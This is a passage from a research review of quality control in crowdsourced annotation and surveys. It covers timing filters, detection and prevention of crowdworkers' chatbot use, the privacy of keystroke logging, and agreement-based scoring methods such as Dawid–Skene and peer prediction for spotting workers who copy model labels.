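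A filter based on persistent speeding would also have removed far more young people than old ones. More than 40% of respondents aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with less than 5% of those aged 65 and over. Faster reading probably explains some of the difference, but young speeders were more likely to straightline than other young people.

If speeding causes poor answers, slowing people down should improve them. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues tested this in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (2017) by showing a message to people who answered faster than 350 milliseconds per word. The message said they seemed to have answered very quickly and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. Across six experiments, people who saw such messages sped on 10% to 24% fewer questions than speeders who saw none.

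Their answers hardly improved, however. In the experiment with arithmetic questions, 22.6% of people in the group that could receive messages got at least six of seven right, compared with 22.0% in the control group. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 22.2% among people with some college education, but fell slightly among those with more education and those with less. The rise is weak evidence, since it was barely significant and appeared in only one of three subgroups. The messages also reduced later straightlining in that experiment, from 12.8% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on it in the three other experiments that measured it. Speeding therefore seems more useful as a sign of low effort than as something requesters can easily correct to get more accurate answers.

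### Whether faster labelling is worse

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test in labelling, using 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth of seven batches. Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

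The researchers conclude that speed does not predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their pace had levelled off. The distribution of time gaps was almost the same for tweets on which all three agreed as for the other tweets.

That result is less conclusive than it looks, because two effects could cancel out. People label a tweet quickly when it is easy, which should go with high agreement, but also when they are not thinking, which should go with low agreement. Two of the three students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were working on autopilot.

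Agreement may not have measured careful work very well either. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. Another possibility is that the students were sitting together and talking, though they could not see one another's labels in the software.

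Practice can make people faster without making them careless. Markiewicz and colleagues asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. The median time per text fell from 5.49 minutes in the first round to 4.69 in the repeat round, while agreement barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.319, then 0.327). A language model given 30 labelled examples also matched the annotators' majority labels for other texts slightly better when the examples had labels from the repeat round, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap.

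The annotators must have worked faster partly because they had seen the texts before. They had also labelled the texts used to test the model, so the higher score may only reflect that their labelling habits had become more consistent. The study is still reasonable evidence that working moderately faster does not necessarily make labels worse.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) offers evidence for the opposite view. Crowdworkers judged whether statements were true in four batches, averaging 222, 168, 182 and 140 seconds per document. Quality declined in the later batches, and the paper suggests that workers may have paid less attention or put less effort into finding evidence. But workers sped up within each task too, which it attributes to learning. With only four batches, it is hard to tell how much the shorter times contributed to the decline.

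In the political text experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, crowdworkers' total time did not reliably predict how well they agreed with the human coders. The researchers had planned to use the time spent on each text but could not recover it because the texts appeared in random order. Total time is a crude substitute, since a worker may rush the difficult texts and take a break at another point.

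These studies mostly compare normal work with somewhat faster normal work. Even a gap of 9 seconds is well above the minimum of 4.8 seconds needed to read a 16-word tweet, and Markiewicz and colleagues had already excluded everything under a minute. The results are a good reason not to penalise annotators for getting faster, but they provide little evidence about people who answer in a twentieth of the usual time.

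### Fast readers and slow clickers

A timing filter can wrongly flag a skilled annotator who works quickly or pass someone who is slow because they are doing something else.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a possible example of the first. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories, each story about 500 words long. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which would require reading more than 500 words a minute even if the six judgements took no time. The slowest student's median was 418 seconds.

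The researchers kept the quickest annotator's work, explaining that this person was an English major and professional reader who had worked at a steady pace throughout. Removing this annotator's judgements also changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, less than removing some of the slower annotators did.

The reading experience is a plausible explanation, but the other two reasons are weak. Someone who skims every pair can also keep a steady pace. The seven annotators as a group preferred one type of model in only 55.2% of cases, so removing one who had flipped a coin throughout would have raised that figure by just 0.9 points ((7 × 55.2 − 50) / 6 = 56.1). Each annotator received $100 regardless of time, so they all had a financial reason to hurry. The quickest earned about $46 an hour and the slowest about $14. None of this proves that the quickest annotator was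 careless, and the times alone are not enough to tell.

Whether a timing filter flagged the quickest annotator would have depended on an almost arbitrary choice of rule. According to an earlier version of the paper, the median across all the annotators' judgements was 5.2 minutes. A limit of half the median (156 seconds) would flag the quickest annotator's typical judgement, but a limit of one third (104 seconds) would not. A floor of 300 milliseconds per word, or about 5 minutes per judgement, would flag nearly half of all the judgements in the study.

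The second mistake, accepting careless work because it was slow, is harder to correct. An annotator who guesses but stops to answer a few messages before submitting looks thorough, and anyone who learns the minimum time can wait until it has passed. Annotators paid by the hour gain nothing by finishing an item early and may earn more by leaving it open. An upper time limit would catch some of them, but Conrad and colleagues note that very slow answers can also come from people working hard on a difficult question.

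Chatbots make slow but poor work more likely. Copying the text, waiting for a reply and pasting it back all take time. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot users took longer than other people (a median of 607 seconds compared with 372), although the difference was not statistically significant. Many researchers still look for speed. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use named speed as a sign of it. When the task is comparing two long answers, using a chatbot could be quicker than reading them, so a filter for fast work may catch some people who submit the chatbot's verdict immediately. It will miss anyone who reads the reply or waits a couple of minutes. An AI agent can also take longer than a person would.

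### What a timing filter can still do

A low fixed minimum time can remove work done too fast for anyone to have done it properly. For the tax question, a limit of 30 seconds would flag only people who read faster than 1,300 words a minute or did not read everything. The requester should first exempt items that need no full reading, such as pairs in which one answer is in the wrong language. Requesters can easily find a sensible limit by trying the task themselves, as Hayashi and colleagues did.

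The software can also show a message to annotators who answer too quickly, while they are still working. In experiments by Conrad and colleagues, a single message reduced speeding about as much as a message after every fast answer, and very few people abandoned the survey. A careful annotator who is flagged by mistake loses only a few seconds reading a message, but would lose their pay if the work were rejected. The messages did not clearly improve accuracy, so the requester would still need another way to check the labels.

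Above the minimum, a short time is better treated as a reason to check the annotator's work. *SLVMEval* combined it with two other signs: repeated disagreement on items where nearly everyone else agreed, and very low accuracy on tasks that most workers got right. Someone reviewed the work of people who showed several of these signs before excluding them. The other two signs should help distinguish annotators who are merely quick from those who click at random, since random clicking will probably produce more disagreement and lower accuracy.

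## Detecting and discouraging language model use

A worker who copies answers from a good chatbot will usually get gold questions right, and may pass a timing filter because copying takes a while. To find out whether a model supplied an answer, requesters need other evidence, such as the wording of the answer, a record of how it was entered, or the worker's account. They can also try to stop workers from using chatbots.

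### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Some classifiers learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others run the passage through a language model and measure how predictable the words are, since models tend to produce likely ones.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on short survey answers. They started with answers from three surveys from before 2020, which people must have written themselves. They then had language models polish these answers, answer the questions from scratch, or act as agents that imitated one respondent throughout a survey. The table gives the AUC of the best detector in each case (guessing would score 0.5).

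| What the model did | PhD student survey | Social media survey | Mental health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished a person's answer | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Answered from scratch | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Imitated a respondent | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

These figures are optimistic, because a requester would not know in advance which of the six detectors would do best. A requester who wants few false alarms must also set a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best existing detectors caught 12% of the surveys that agents completed. A new method by Wang and colleagues caught 28%. The method uses all of a respondent's answers together, because agents answered more optional questions than people did and their answers varied less in length. It needs several written answers from each respondent, which many labelling tasks don't collect.

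Some detectors cannot process very short answers. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) checked survey responses both by hand and with an automatic detector. In one survey, 47 of the 81 responses were too short for the detector. In another, the detector gave a 0% probability of AI use to 10 of the 41 responses that the reviewers found suspicious, and flagged 10 that the reviewers had accepted. Nobody knew which respondents had used AI, so it is unclear whether the reviewers or the detector made more mistakes.

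False positives are easier to measure, because researchers can run a detector on text from before chatbots were widely available. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes a test of language models as detectors, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged about 6% of answers from studies before 2022 and the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%.

Commercial detectors can do much better on long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI". False positives became more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they both counted that label and accepted less confident verdicts. Requesters who want to catch people who had only some help from a chatbot will therefore wrongly flag more people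 who had none. Essays are also much longer than the sentence or two that an annotator might write to justify a label.

Classifiers seem to work best when researchers train them for a particular task, as in the Mechanical Turk summarising study. But this requires similar writing from before ChatGPT, which few new labelling projects will have.

### Paste and keystroke logs

A web page can record what people type and paste, where they click, and when they switch to another tab. Xu and Malkin collected all of this in their survey on drones and privacy, which 250 Americans with approval ratings above 98% took in July and August 2025. There were five groups:

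| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Baseline, 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by other signs |

A single copy or paste was weak evidence of language model use, since 30.7% of the 199 people who could copy and paste did so at least once. The researchers looked for people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, as someone using a chatbot would. They also flagged people who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, and anyone who admitted using AI. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button in ChatGPT, and deleted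 them before submitting.

Xu and Malkin did not know who had really used a chatbot. They devised their rules after inspecting everyone's data by hand, so flagging everyone they suspected does not show that the rules are accurate. A log can show that text came from outside the page but not what produced it, and some people may write their answers in another program. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 8% versus 83.7%, but they could easily account for some of the four people flagged in the Prolific baseline group.

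Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on false positives. Their typing test checks for unusually fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes and suspicious patterns of pasting. It flagged none of the 211 people tested in person, so its false positive rate in that setting is probably below 1.5%. The rate may be higher among people working at home, who have more opportunity to paste from their own notes.

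Prolific sells requesters a similar check, which covers more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and tab switching. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, 98.7% of the check's flags were correct, and it flagged 0.6% of genuine answers.

Tab switching is much weaker evidence by itself. Xu and Malkin also tested a rule that flagged everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open questions. It agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of participants, which they call surprisingly high, but flagging nobody would have given 77% agreement because 153 of the 199 participants were not suspected of using a language model. Their figures imply that the tab rule flagged 24 of the 46 suspected users and 18 of the other 153 people. Mouse clicks did not help distinguish the two groups, who clicked about equally often.

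### Human readers

Many requesters check for language model use by reading the answers. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) found that people correctly identified whether a person or a model had written an answer 76% of the time. The paper concluded that this was too unreliable to protect data quality, but that the automatic detectors of the time were "completely unusable".

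Xu and Malkin had two raters judge how likely each participant was to have used a model, and averaged their scores. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72). The main rules had also flagged 80% of the people the raters suspected. The raters accepted 11 people whom those rules had flagged, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged, mostly on Prolific.

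The raters also gave suspected chatbot users higher scores for polish and detail. If readers treat these qualities as signs of AI, honest people who write careful, detailed answers are the most likely to be wrongly suspected. This could explain why most of the raters' apparent false alarms were on Prolific, although without ground truth, some of these people may have used a chatbot.

### Direct and unusual questions

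Researchers can also ask people whether they used AI. Xu and Malkin did so at the end of their survey and promised that the answer would not affect payment. None of the 150 Prolific participants said yes, although the paste rules had flagged five of them. In the baseline group on Mechanical Turk, 19 of 49 said yes, and the paste rules had flagged 17 of those 19. Some people may have said yes because they were clicking at random.

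A larger experiment on Prolific produced similar results. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) found strong signs of ChatGPT use among 31 of 720 workers, who had either finished their summaries implausibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using it, but so did another 31 workers who had shown neither sign. Asking workers about their use therefore finds some users whom other methods miss, even though many will not answer truthfully.

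Some questions can expose chatbot use because people and models tend to answer them differently. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The others more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others said it was round or a circle.

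Naming a scientist is therefore a fairly strong sign of language model use, but it misses about two thirds of suspected users. Calling a ball spherical catches more of them but could wrongly flag up to 31% of other people. As with the other answers in this survey, some of the contrast may reflect differences between the platforms.

Researchers have also tried questions that a model can answer but most people can't. In Gordon's test, two such questions caught 47% of AI agents and wrongly flagged 31% of people, which is only slightly better than chance. A multi-part version was one of the most effective tests Zhang and colleagues tried. Together with their typing test, it flagged only 1.4% of the people who took the survey in person. The results evidently depend heavily on the questions, so requesters should test questions on people before using them to detect models.

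### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the submissions it flags if few workers use language models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of submissions made with a model's help and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are assisted, it catches 270 and wrongly flags 35, so 89% of the flagged submissions are assisted. If ten are assisted, it catches nine and wrongly flags about 50, so 15% of the flagged submissions are assisted. Both rates are realistic, since about 30% of workers used a model in the summarising studies, but about 1% of submissions across Prolific involved ChatGPT.

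The table shows the share of flags that would be right for three detectors:

| Detector | 30% assisted | 10% assisted | 1% assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.6% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 89% | 67% | 15% |
| Catches 12%, wrongly flags 5% | 51% | 21% | 2% |

The last row uses the results of the best existing text detectors on surveys completed by agents. The first row uses the false positive rate that Prolific reports for its own check. Prolific also reports that 98.7% of flags were correct, but that figure depends on how many of the test answers involved AI. If only 1% of submissions were AI-assisted, a detector with Prolific's false positive rate would be right in 63% of its flags, even if it caught every assisted submission.

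At the 1% rate, a requester who withheld pay from everyone flagged by the detector in the middle row would deny it to five or six honest workers for every chatbot user. Paying for flagged answers but excluding them from the analysis does less harm, because the requester loses only about 5% of the good data.

The benefit of removing assisted answers may also be small when they are rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which an experimental effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrank to 0.36 when 10% of responses were assisted. The simulation is by Asher and co-authors, who have also built a keystroke-based tool for detecting chatbot use. If the loss is proportional to the share of assisted responses, the effect would shrink only to 0.396 when 1% are assisted. But Sehgal and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a 4.4% rate of assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage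 points, so the damage depends on what the researcher is measuring.

Requesters can be more confident that a submission was assisted when two kinds of evidence point to it. If two detectors each catch 90% of assisted submissions, wrongly flag 5% of the others and make their mistakes independently, about 77% of the submissions that both flag will be assisted, even if only 1% of all submissions are. Combining detectors helps less when they rely on similar evidence. A text classifier and a human reader may both suspect someone who writes formal, polished English, whereas a paste log does not depend on writing style.

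Because a few workers account for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about each worker across studies. Suppose a detector with a 5% false positive rate checks 20 submissions from each worker. If its mistakes are independent, an honest worker has a 1.6% chance of getting four or more flags, while someone who uses a chatbot every time will almost certainly get at least four. But the mistakes may not be independent, since an honest worker who always writes answers in another program might be flagged every time. The platform would also miss people who use a chatbot only occasionally.

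### What researchers do now

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly in language processing and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Researchers with more than five years of experience were more likely to have noticed it (60%), which suggests that some of the others had missed it. People who worry about the problem may have been more likely to take the survey, and nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

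Most of the 44 relied on impressions of the text. Twenty-eight noticed a writing style typical of AI, and 19 mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic. Twenty-eight had also looked for very fast work, and 14 had noticed similar answers from different workers. Only five had used automatic detectors, which OpenAI tells reviewers of its contractors' work to avoid. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, which was probably the clearest evidence any of the 44 had.

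The researchers' responses varied widely, and each researcher could report more than one. More than half (25) excluded the suspected answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately, and six included them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against the workers. Some rejections may have been justified, but few of these researchers could have known how often their methods wrongly flagged honest workers.

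Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected some chatbot use before they collected their data, and 31 of these had taken precautions. Twenty-one used warnings, 19 used attention checks, which current models pass easily, and ten disabled copying and pasting. Five of the ten who took no precautions said they had not known what to do.

### Requests and obstacles

Preventing language model use avoids having to accuse workers of it. The best evidence on whether prevention works comes from the July 2023 Prolific experiment, in which 720 workers each summarised a medical abstract. The researchers randomly varied whether the instructions mentioned AI and whether workers could easily copy the text into a chatbot. The direct request told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said that the researchers would be monitoring. The indirect request asked them to do their best to summarise the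 abstract in their own words.

An earlier version of the article, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), gives the share of summaries that a text classifier estimated to be LLM-assisted in each group:

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

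Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut estimated use by just over 40%. Each group had only about 80 people, so comparisons between individual groups are uncertain. In an analysis of all nine groups together, the direct request and the two obstacles each significantly reduced use, but the indirect request did not.

The direct request may have discouraged honesty more than it discouraged chatbot use. When workers faced no other obstacle, the request cut the share who admitted using ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro warn that strict measures can make people less willing to admit what they did. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites a figure from Prolific that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted responses by more than 60%, whereas the direct request alone lowered the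 classifier's estimate by only 13%.

Workers who were directly asked not to use chatbots also included fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, even among summaries classified as human-written. The researchers suggest that these workers may have been reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Summaries classified as AI-generated kept more of the key terms (40.1%, compared with 31.2% for the others). Discouraging AI use may therefore produce worse summaries for a requester who only wants accuracy, though a requester who wants to know how people summarise may accept that loss.

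Xu and Malkin also asked one group on Prolific not to use AI. Suspected use fell from four of 50 people to none of 50, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Researchers disabled copying and pasting for a group on Mechanical Turk and got worse results, with 29.4% of the group giving poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" when asked about rules for handling data. Mechanical Turk already had a reputation for careless work, so the restriction may not have caused all of these. But some people who would otherwise have pasted a chatbot's answer may have typed whatever was quickest.

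The restriction may also have reduced chatbot use less than it seems. The researchers could no longer use their paste rules, so they estimated from other signs that at least 27.5% of the restricted group had used a model, compared with 83.7% of the baseline group. The share of people who admitted using AI, measured the same way in both groups, fell only from 38.8% to 31.4%. Keystroke data were missing for 13.7% of the restricted group but for nobody in the other groups, which suggests that some people had interfered with the page.

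Simple requests can have more effect on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to complete versions of the survey, with 30 attempts per agent on each version. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the baseline survey 17 times but never completed the version that asked for no AI. Perplexity's agent completed the baseline 21 times and the no-AI version seven times. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey, they nearly always reported that AI was involved. These results apply to ordinary commercial agents at that time, and an agent built to make money from surveys could behave quite differently.

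### Privacy and consent

Keystroke logs can contain more than a requester needs. They may record sentences that people deleted before submitting, and a log of pasted text can include a private message that someone pasted by mistake. Xu and Malkin told participants in a consent form that the study would record their internet addresses, mouse movements, clicks and everything they typed. They recommend logging, but say that researchers should disclose it and that collecting unnecessary data can raise privacy concerns.

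Some rules, such as those based on the number or length of pastes, work without storing any text. To check whether pasted text came from the task itself, the software could compare the two in the worker's browser and send the requester only the result.

Monitoring is probably harder to refuse in a long labelling job than in a five-minute survey, because an annotator who objects may lose weeks of income. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. The random screenshots that "Bob" described could easily capture private messages in another window.

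### Labels without text

Nearly all these methods need free text, so they miss annotators who ask a chatbot which answer is better and click its choice. The software can still record tab switches, but this check missed about half of the suspected users in the drone survey. The requester can also ask annotators whether they used AI, though many who did will deny it.

Prolific's check for chatbot use has the same limitation. As Sehgal and colleagues point out, it covers only open-ended questions. In their data, 42.5% of assisted submissions involved no help with free text, so even a check that caught every assisted written answer would miss them. Prolific's newer check for bots works on every type of question, but it looks for AI agents, not people who consult a chatbot.

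Some requesters, including NVIDIA, ask annotators to write a reason for each choice, which gives a detector text to examine. These reasons are often too short for reliable detection. Even a correct flag would show only that a model helped write the reason. The annotator may have chosen the label and then asked a chatbot to explain it, or may have taken both from the chatbot.

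## Judging workers by their agreement with one another

A requester who collects several labels per item can compare workers even if every answer is a single click and nobody knows the correct labels. The obvious method is to count how often each worker agrees with the rest, but a worker who always picks the most common label can score well. Statisticians and economists have developed better comparisons, including a recent one meant to catch workers who copy labels from a language model.

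### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records, even when nobody can find out the true facts.

In labelling, the requester's software starts by guessing the true label of each item, usually by majority vote. It treats these guesses as correct and works out how often each worker gets each label wrong. It then guesses the labels again, giving more weight to workers who seem more accurate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. For each item, the probability that the true label is *c* is proportional to

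P(*c*) × P(first worker's answer | *c*) × P(second worker's answer | *c*) × …

Here P(*c*) is how common the label is, and the other terms come from the estimated error rates. Multiplying the terms assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Dan answer the same long series of yes/no items, with both answers equally common. Ana and Ben are each right 90% of the time. Dan clicks at random on most items and is right 60% of the time. The software's estimates of their accuracy would change as follows:

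| | Ana | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 91% | 91% | 67% |
| After one update | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| After two updates | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The software can identify Dan because random answers agree with nobody's much more than chance would produce. Ana and Ben agree on 82% of items, but Dan agrees with each of them on only 58%. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, show that three workers' error rates can be calculated directly from these figures. If *q* is the share of items on which two workers agree, Dan's error rate is

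½ − √[(*q*(Dan, Ana) − ½)(*q*(Dan, Ben) − ½) / (2(*q*(Ana, Ben) − ½))]

The formula gives ½ − √(0.08 × 0.08 / 0.64), or 40%, which is correct. It assumes that every worker does better than guessing and is equally likely to err on "yes" and "no" items.

### Why copiers look accurate

Now suppose that Ben and Dan both copy a model that is right 80% of the time, while Ana still works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Dan agree on every item, and Ana agrees with each of them on 74%. The same formula gives an error rate of 0% for Ben and Dan and 26% for Ana, so the most accurate worker looks like the worst. Repeated updating doesn't help, because the two copiers win every majority vote and the software rates them as perfect from the start.

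Errors that only partly overlap can also cause this problem. In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) modeled three observers who each miss 25% of real cases and wrongly flag 25% of healthy people, two of whom tend to make the same mistakes. With 40% of people ill and the greatest overlap in errors Torrance considered, the two linked observers appeared to miss only 6% of cases and wrongly flag 14% of healthy people. The independent observer appeared to miss 36% and wrongly flag 33%.

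Milder correlations between workers' errors may do little harm. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997) report that the bias is often fairly small, but can be serious when a condition is rare and false positives are common. A labelling task that looks for rare abusive comments could have both problems. Joglekar and colleagues found that their confidence intervals for workers' error rates were mostly reliable on three real datasets, even though workers tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

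More independent workers also help. Three workers answering yes/no items produce eight possible patterns of answers, just enough to estimate the error rates. A fourth worker adds enough information to test whether errors are independent, and Torrance found that this test detected linked errors fairly well. But linked errors could come from copying or from hard items that mislead everyone.

Researchers who combine the judgements of several language models have a similar problem. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) gives less weight to AI agents whose errors are linked. *JABER* (2026) describes a system that, when judgements agree, considers whether the label is correct or the judgements share a bias, and uses this to decide whether to collect another. However, a requester usually doesn't know which crowdworkers used a model, and two workers who nearly always agree may both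 be good at the job.

### Peer prediction

Economists developed peer prediction to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. In the version most relevant to labelling, a worker earns credit for agreeing with a peer on the same item and loses credit for agreeing with that peer on different items. Matches on different items, such as one worker labelling comment 12 "toxic" and another labelling comment 57 "toxic", show how often two workers would agree by chance, regardless of the comments' content.

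For yes/no items, the expected score is

P(agree on the same item) − P(agree on different items)

This is the top half of the formula for Cohen's kappa, *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ.

Suppose that 5% of comments are toxic and that honest workers correctly label 90% of the toxic comments and 90% of the rest. They will call 14% of comments toxic and agree with one another on 82% of comments. Their labels for two different comments will match 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76). The difference, 0.06, is their score. Someone who always clicks "not toxic" agrees with an honest worker on 86% of comments, so a simple count of agreements would rank this person above honest workers. But this person's labels also match an honest worker's labels for different comments 86% of the time, so the score is zero, as it is for random clicking.

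Workers can still raise their scores by copying a model. If two workers copy the same model, and it labels 14% of comments toxic, their labels match 100% of the time on the same comment and 76% of the time on two different comments. Their score with each other is the difference, 0.24, which is four times that of two honest workers.

### Comparing workers within the model's labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted peer prediction to deal with this. The requester first has a language model label the items, then sorts them into groups by the model's label. Within each group, the requester calculates how often a worker agrees with peers on the same item and subtracts how often they agree on different items. The worker's final score is the average across groups, weighted by the share of items in each:

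*S* = Σₖ P(*Z* = *k*) × [P(agree on the same item | *Z* = *k*) − P(agree on different items | *Z* = *k*)]

Here *Z* is the model's label, and *k* stands for each possible label in turn. In the second term, the model must have given both items the same label.

Suppose that honest workers answer "yes" to 70% of the items that the model labels "yes". If two honest workers judge different items from this group, their answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they judge the same item, their answers match 75% of the time, because the items differ in ways that the model's label doesn't capture. For example, the model may label both a threat and a quoted song lyric "toxic", while most people object only to the threat. A copier answers "yes" to all of these items, so an honest worker's answer matches the copier's 70% of the time, whether or not they judge the same item.

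| Pair of workers | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 75% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Honest worker and copier | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Honest worker and someone who copies a random half | 72.5% | 64% | 0.085 |

The requester then does the same for items that the model labels "no". If these make up 60% of the total and two honest workers score 0.12 on them, the workers' overall score is 0.14 (0.4 × 0.17 + 0.6 × 0.12). A worker who copies all their answers from the model still scores zero.

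On scales with more than two options, two different answers count as agreeing if workers give them to the same item more often than chance would predict. So "slightly better" and "much better" might count as a match.

The method works without free text, but it needs several workers to label the same items, so a requester who buys only one label per item can't use it. Each worker must also label enough of these items for a reliable estimate.

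### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of subjective judgements. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and the average worker judged 73. The second dataset contains 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary annotators and two experts.

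Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied a language model on every item. Others answered at random, or gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed on the rest. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the workers. The researchers then measured how well different scores separated all the cheaters from the original workers. The table gives the average AUC when the copied model was GPT-4 and the requester also used GPT-4:

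| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Peer prediction within the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the comments, the new method was only slightly better than ordinary peer prediction. The difference was much larger for preferences, where the older methods sometimes failed badly. In the worst tenth of trials, the AUC for Dawid–Skene was 0.41 or lower, so it tended to rate cheaters above honest workers. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77.

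The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-3.5 and three small open models, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Across all five models and four tasks, the new method had an average AUC ranging from 0.78 to 0.94 and was best or joint best in 15 of the 20 combinations. But on preferences, Dawid–Skene did at least as well with every model except GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97.

A likely reason is that GPT-4's answers were harder to tell from people's. On preferences, GPT-4's answers were more closely related to a human annotator's than two experts' answers were to each other. A weaker model's answers stand out more, so ordinary methods can find them. Current models are much stronger than any of the five, so the GPT-4 results are more relevant, though they may still be a poor guide to how well the method would work today.

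An AUC of 0.85 also allows many errors. If the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers would catch about 43% of cheaters. Among 1,000 workers, 100 of them cheaters, the requester would flag about 43 cheaters and 45 honest workers. With an AUC of 0.94, the requester could catch about 71 cheaters while flagging the same number of honest workers.

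These figures combine all three types of cheater, so they do not show how many of the copiers the method would catch. Real copiers may also behave less predictably than simulated ones, for example by using a chatbot only when they are tired. But some of the original workers may also have cheated, which would make the method appear to make more false accusations than it did.

### When the method fails

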